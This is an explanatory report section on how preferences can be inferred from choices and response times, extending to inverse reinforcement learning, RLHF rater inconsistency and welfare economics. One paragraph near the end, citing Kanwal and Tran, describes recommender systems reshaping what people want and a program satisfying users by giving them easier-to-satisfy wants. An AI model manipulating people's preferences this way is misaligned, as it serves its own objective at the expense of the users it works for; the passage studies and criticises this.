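Response times can replace some of the assumptions about noise that an observer would otherwise need. In the example at the start of this section, Marta preferred tea by a penny on most mornings and coffee by threepence on a few. If people decide faster when the difference is larger, she should choose coffee more quickly than tea. An observer who timed her choices would then have a reason not to infer that tea is worth more to her just because she chooses it more often.

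Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer turn this into a precise condition. Let p be the share of mornings on which Marta chooses tea, and let F_tea(t) and F_coffee(t) be the shares of her tea and coffee choices that she makes within t seconds. Her choices reveal that tea is worth at least as much to her on average if

p × F_tea(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_coffee(t) for every t.

At every time cut-off, she must have chosen tea at least as often as coffee up to then. Suppose she made three tea choices and one coffee choice within one second, nine and three within two seconds, and all thirteen and seven within three. If the condition also holds at every other cut-off, she prefers tea. If she instead made five coffee choices and only one tea choice in the first second, the condition fails and the observer cannot tell which drink she prefers.

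With symmetric noise, response times can show how she ranks two drinks she has never had to choose between. If she is slow to take tea over juice but quick to take tea over coffee, her preference for tea over juice is the weaker one, so she should prefer juice to coffee. "Slow" should be measured by a cutoff time rather than the average. If she takes tea over juice 80 per cent of the time, the cutoff is the time within which she makes the fastest quarter of those tea choices (0.2/0.8).

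Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues used the condition to test the common-ratio effect in individuals in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*. They asked 115 students in Zurich to choose between the gambles in 18 pairs, and presented each pair eleven times. Preferences met the condition in 89 per cent of cases. Among students whose preferences were clear in both versions of a problem, 52 to 65 per cent preferred the riskier option when both options were uncertain, depending on the amounts. Only 9 to 14 per cent preferred it when the alternative was certain. This is the best evidence that the common-ratio effect is more than noise, because it compares each person with herself and does not assume that errors are symmetric.

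The 89 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because in 42 per cent of cases a student gave the same answer all eleven times, which meets the condition automatically. In other cases, whether the condition is met can depend on two or three response times for the less popular option. The condition also failed more often in other datasets, for 23 to 43 per cent of choices.

The method also assumes that, apart from unrelated noise, speed depends only on the size of the utility difference. Habit breaks this assumption. Someone who has no preference between tea and coffee, but whose habit gives tea a head start, chooses tea more often and more quickly, so the condition would wrongly classify her habit as a preference.

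### Preferences made up on the spot

All these methods assume that people already have a preference to recover. Many psychologists doubt this and think people construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever comes to mind and whatever the question emphasises. If they are right, Marta forms her preference when she is asked "tea or coffee?", and her answer is not an imprecise report of one she already had.

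In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a pattern they called coherent arbitrariness. They asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered more, so the amounts were arbitrary, but nearly all the students agreed on which of two similar goods was worth more. Later experimenters, including Drew Fudenberg and Zacharias Maniadis, found much weaker effects. Even an effect as large as the original one casts more doubt on the prices people state than on their rankings. An arbitrary number may raise what Marta would pay for both tea and coffee without changing which she chooses when both are free.

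Choosing may also change what people want. A shopper who bought a shampoo in a hurry may later remember buying it and infer that she likes it. For decades, psychologists tested for this by asking people to rate some objects, choose between two they had rated about equally, and rate them again. People usually rated the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower.

But stable preferences would produce the same result. Suppose Marta's true ratings of two paintings are 6 and 4, and by chance she gives both a 5. She will probably choose the first because she already prefers it, and her next ratings will probably be closer to 6 and 4, even though choosing did not change her preferences.

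Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, avoided this problem by deciding at random what people would choose. In the first stage, each participant chose between a target gamble and one that was plainly worse or plainly better, so nearly everyone accepted or rejected the target as planned. In the second stage, participants chose between the same targets and new gambles. Among the 586 people who had chosen as planned throughout the first stage, those who had accepted the targets picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had rejected them 6.02 times.

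So choosing a gamble does not seem, by itself, to make it more attractive. The experiment is weak evidence about difficult choices, because its first stage involved no trade-offs. It also used gambles with stated odds and prizes, which leave people less room for invention than paintings or holidays do.

Nick Chater takes the constructive view furthest, arguing in *The Mind is Flat* that people have no hidden store of desires to consult and improvise them from moment to moment. His article for Warwick Business School describes how this might work. Someone who hears that an animal has escaped from a zoo hurries indoors if she thinks of a lion, a tiger and a leopard, but not if she thinks of a mongoose, a tapir and a platypus. A business plan can look certain to succeed in the evening and doomed the next morning because different precedents come to mind. Chater says that people who answer the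 same question about a gamble twice within an hour contradict themselves about a quarter of the time.

People who improvise in this way can still have preferences that researchers can estimate. If Marta samples from the same memories of tea and coffee every morning, she will choose tea on a steady share of mornings, and the average of all those memories is as good a candidate for her preference as a stored ranking would be. The other evidence suggests that people improvise more in some areas than others, since their answers about familiar sweets were much steadier than their answers to hard gambles. Where people have little experience, the constructive view may well be right, and averaging their answers would then give a precise figure that depends on how the researcher put the question.

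### Machines that learn goals from choices

Programmers face the same inference problem when they want a machine to work out someone's goals by watching her, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function represents the goals by assigning a number to each action in each situation. Researchers often assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they follow the logit rule. This assumption works when mistakes are occasional, but it leads to wrong inferences when someone keeps making the same mistake. If Marta breaks her resolution and drinks coffee every morning, a Boltzmann model will infer that she values coffee highly.

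To correct for such mistakes, a machine would have to learn both what Marta wants and how her wants turn into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behaviour alone cannot reveal both. They represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which includes all her reasoning, biases and habits and converts R into behaviour. An explanation fits if p(R) matches what she does. For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner makes them fit. Suppose Marta has tea every morning:

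| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | Takes the option she values most |
| Anything but tea | Takes the option she values least |
| Nothing in particular | Has tea regardless |

All three explanations make the same predictions in every situation Marta could face, so watching her for longer won't show which one is right. The second row describes Rubinstein and Salant's person with the faulty "operating system". An assistant that picked the wrong explanation could serve Marta very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

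Scientists normally choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning the first row into the second takes only two minus signs, one for the wants and one for the planner, so they are about equally simple. The third row needs only a list of what Marta does. A realistic account would have to separate her goals from her biases, which probably takes a longer program. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore tends to lead to a wrong one.

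The first part of this argument is a short proof. The part about simplicity is less formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that this won't happen in any reasonable language.

Their result shows that people must rely on shared assumptions to judge what Marta wants, for example that people usually pursue what they want. Watching behaviour could never establish these assumptions. The result doesn't rule out knowing what Marta wants, and people do often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. Inferring wants from response times also requires an assumption of this kind, because somebody who always took the worse option might also take it fastest when the difference between the options was greatest.

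Chatbot developers learn what people want mostly from deliberate judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare or score a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined widely used collections of such ratings and counted an inconsistency whenever one rater's scores for two similar exchanges differed by at least 15 points. Typical raters, not only careless ones, were routinely inconsistent in this way. Some of these inconsistencies may be reasonable responses to small differences between the exchanges.

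In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, and favoured the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If raters have the same fixed chance of favouring their usual answer in every pair, that chance is 80 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

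Raters were less consistent when they had called an answer only "slightly better", so the researchers tested models only on pairs where one answer was rated "much better". This makes the test less noisy, but a model can pass it without learning anything about slight preferences. Many slight preferences together are still informative, just as we learn more about Marta from twenty mornings than from any one of them.

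Response times may help here as well. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that they cost almost nothing to collect. In the drift diffusion model they also make the arithmetic simpler. Dividing the difference between the two choice frequencies by the average decision time gives

(P(tea) − P(coffee)) / average time = v/B,

where v is the drift and B the distance to each boundary. For the utility gaps of 1 and 3 used earlier in this report, the results are 0.46/0.92 = 0.5 and 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, so the ratio grows in exact proportion to the gap. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this fact to let a model adjust to a new person from a few examples, which it proves impossible in general from the choices alone. The proof assumes that people decide as the drift diffusion model describes. A rater comparing two long answers spends most of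 her time reading, and that time says nothing about how much she prefers one of them.

A machine can also change the preferences it is trying to learn. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give the example of YouTube recommendations that turn a casual listener into a devoted fan over a weekend. If a program's only aim is to satisfy whatever people want, it can succeed by giving them wants that are easier to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran propose judging a system by how it influences what people come to want. Among other things, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the system should not produce them through manipulation.

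Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much any system has changed anyone. It also raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, since a machine would need to recognise reflective endorsement from what people say and do. Whims make this harder. If Marta asks for coffee three days running after her kitchen assistant starts suggesting it, the assistant may have given her a new taste, or she may have wanted coffee on a whim each time.

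### Judging what is good for someone whose choices conflict

An economist advising a government may not need to know why people choose as they do if their choices are consistent enough. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to compare options using choices alone. Roughly, x is better for a person than y if she sometimes chooses x when both are available and never chooses y. If her choices conflict, the rule does not rank the two. For example, Marta always chooses tea plus five pence over tea alone, so tea plus five pence is better for her. She chooses tea on some mornings and coffee on others, so the rule ranks neither drink above the other.

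Because the rule depends on a person never choosing the worse option, a single slip can stop it from ranking two options. If Marta has a 1 per cent chance of taking the plain tea by mistake each morning, there is an even chance that she will have done so within 69 mornings, and the rule will then no longer rank the money above no money. Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to discard choices that a person made under a misunderstanding, such as picking decaffeinated tea because she thought it would wake her up. Discarding more choices lets the rule rank more options, but the ranking then depends on which choices were discarded.

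*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to identify choices that a person could improve on. An economist can look for specific misconceptions, ask how confident the person is in her decision, or check whether she behaves the same way on a related problem where that behaviour is plainly a mistake. In experiments on risky choices, the three methods identified different choices as improvable and led to conflicting conclusions about which attitudes to risk are legitimate.

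Better methods of spotting mistakes would not show which choice to follow when people change their minds on a whim. Most of the office workers in Amsterdam who ordered fruit took an unhealthy snack when it arrived a week later. They may have understood both decisions. If so, Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks neither snack above the other, and a canteen manager deciding whether to hold people to their orders needs another reason to favour what they wanted last week or what they want now.
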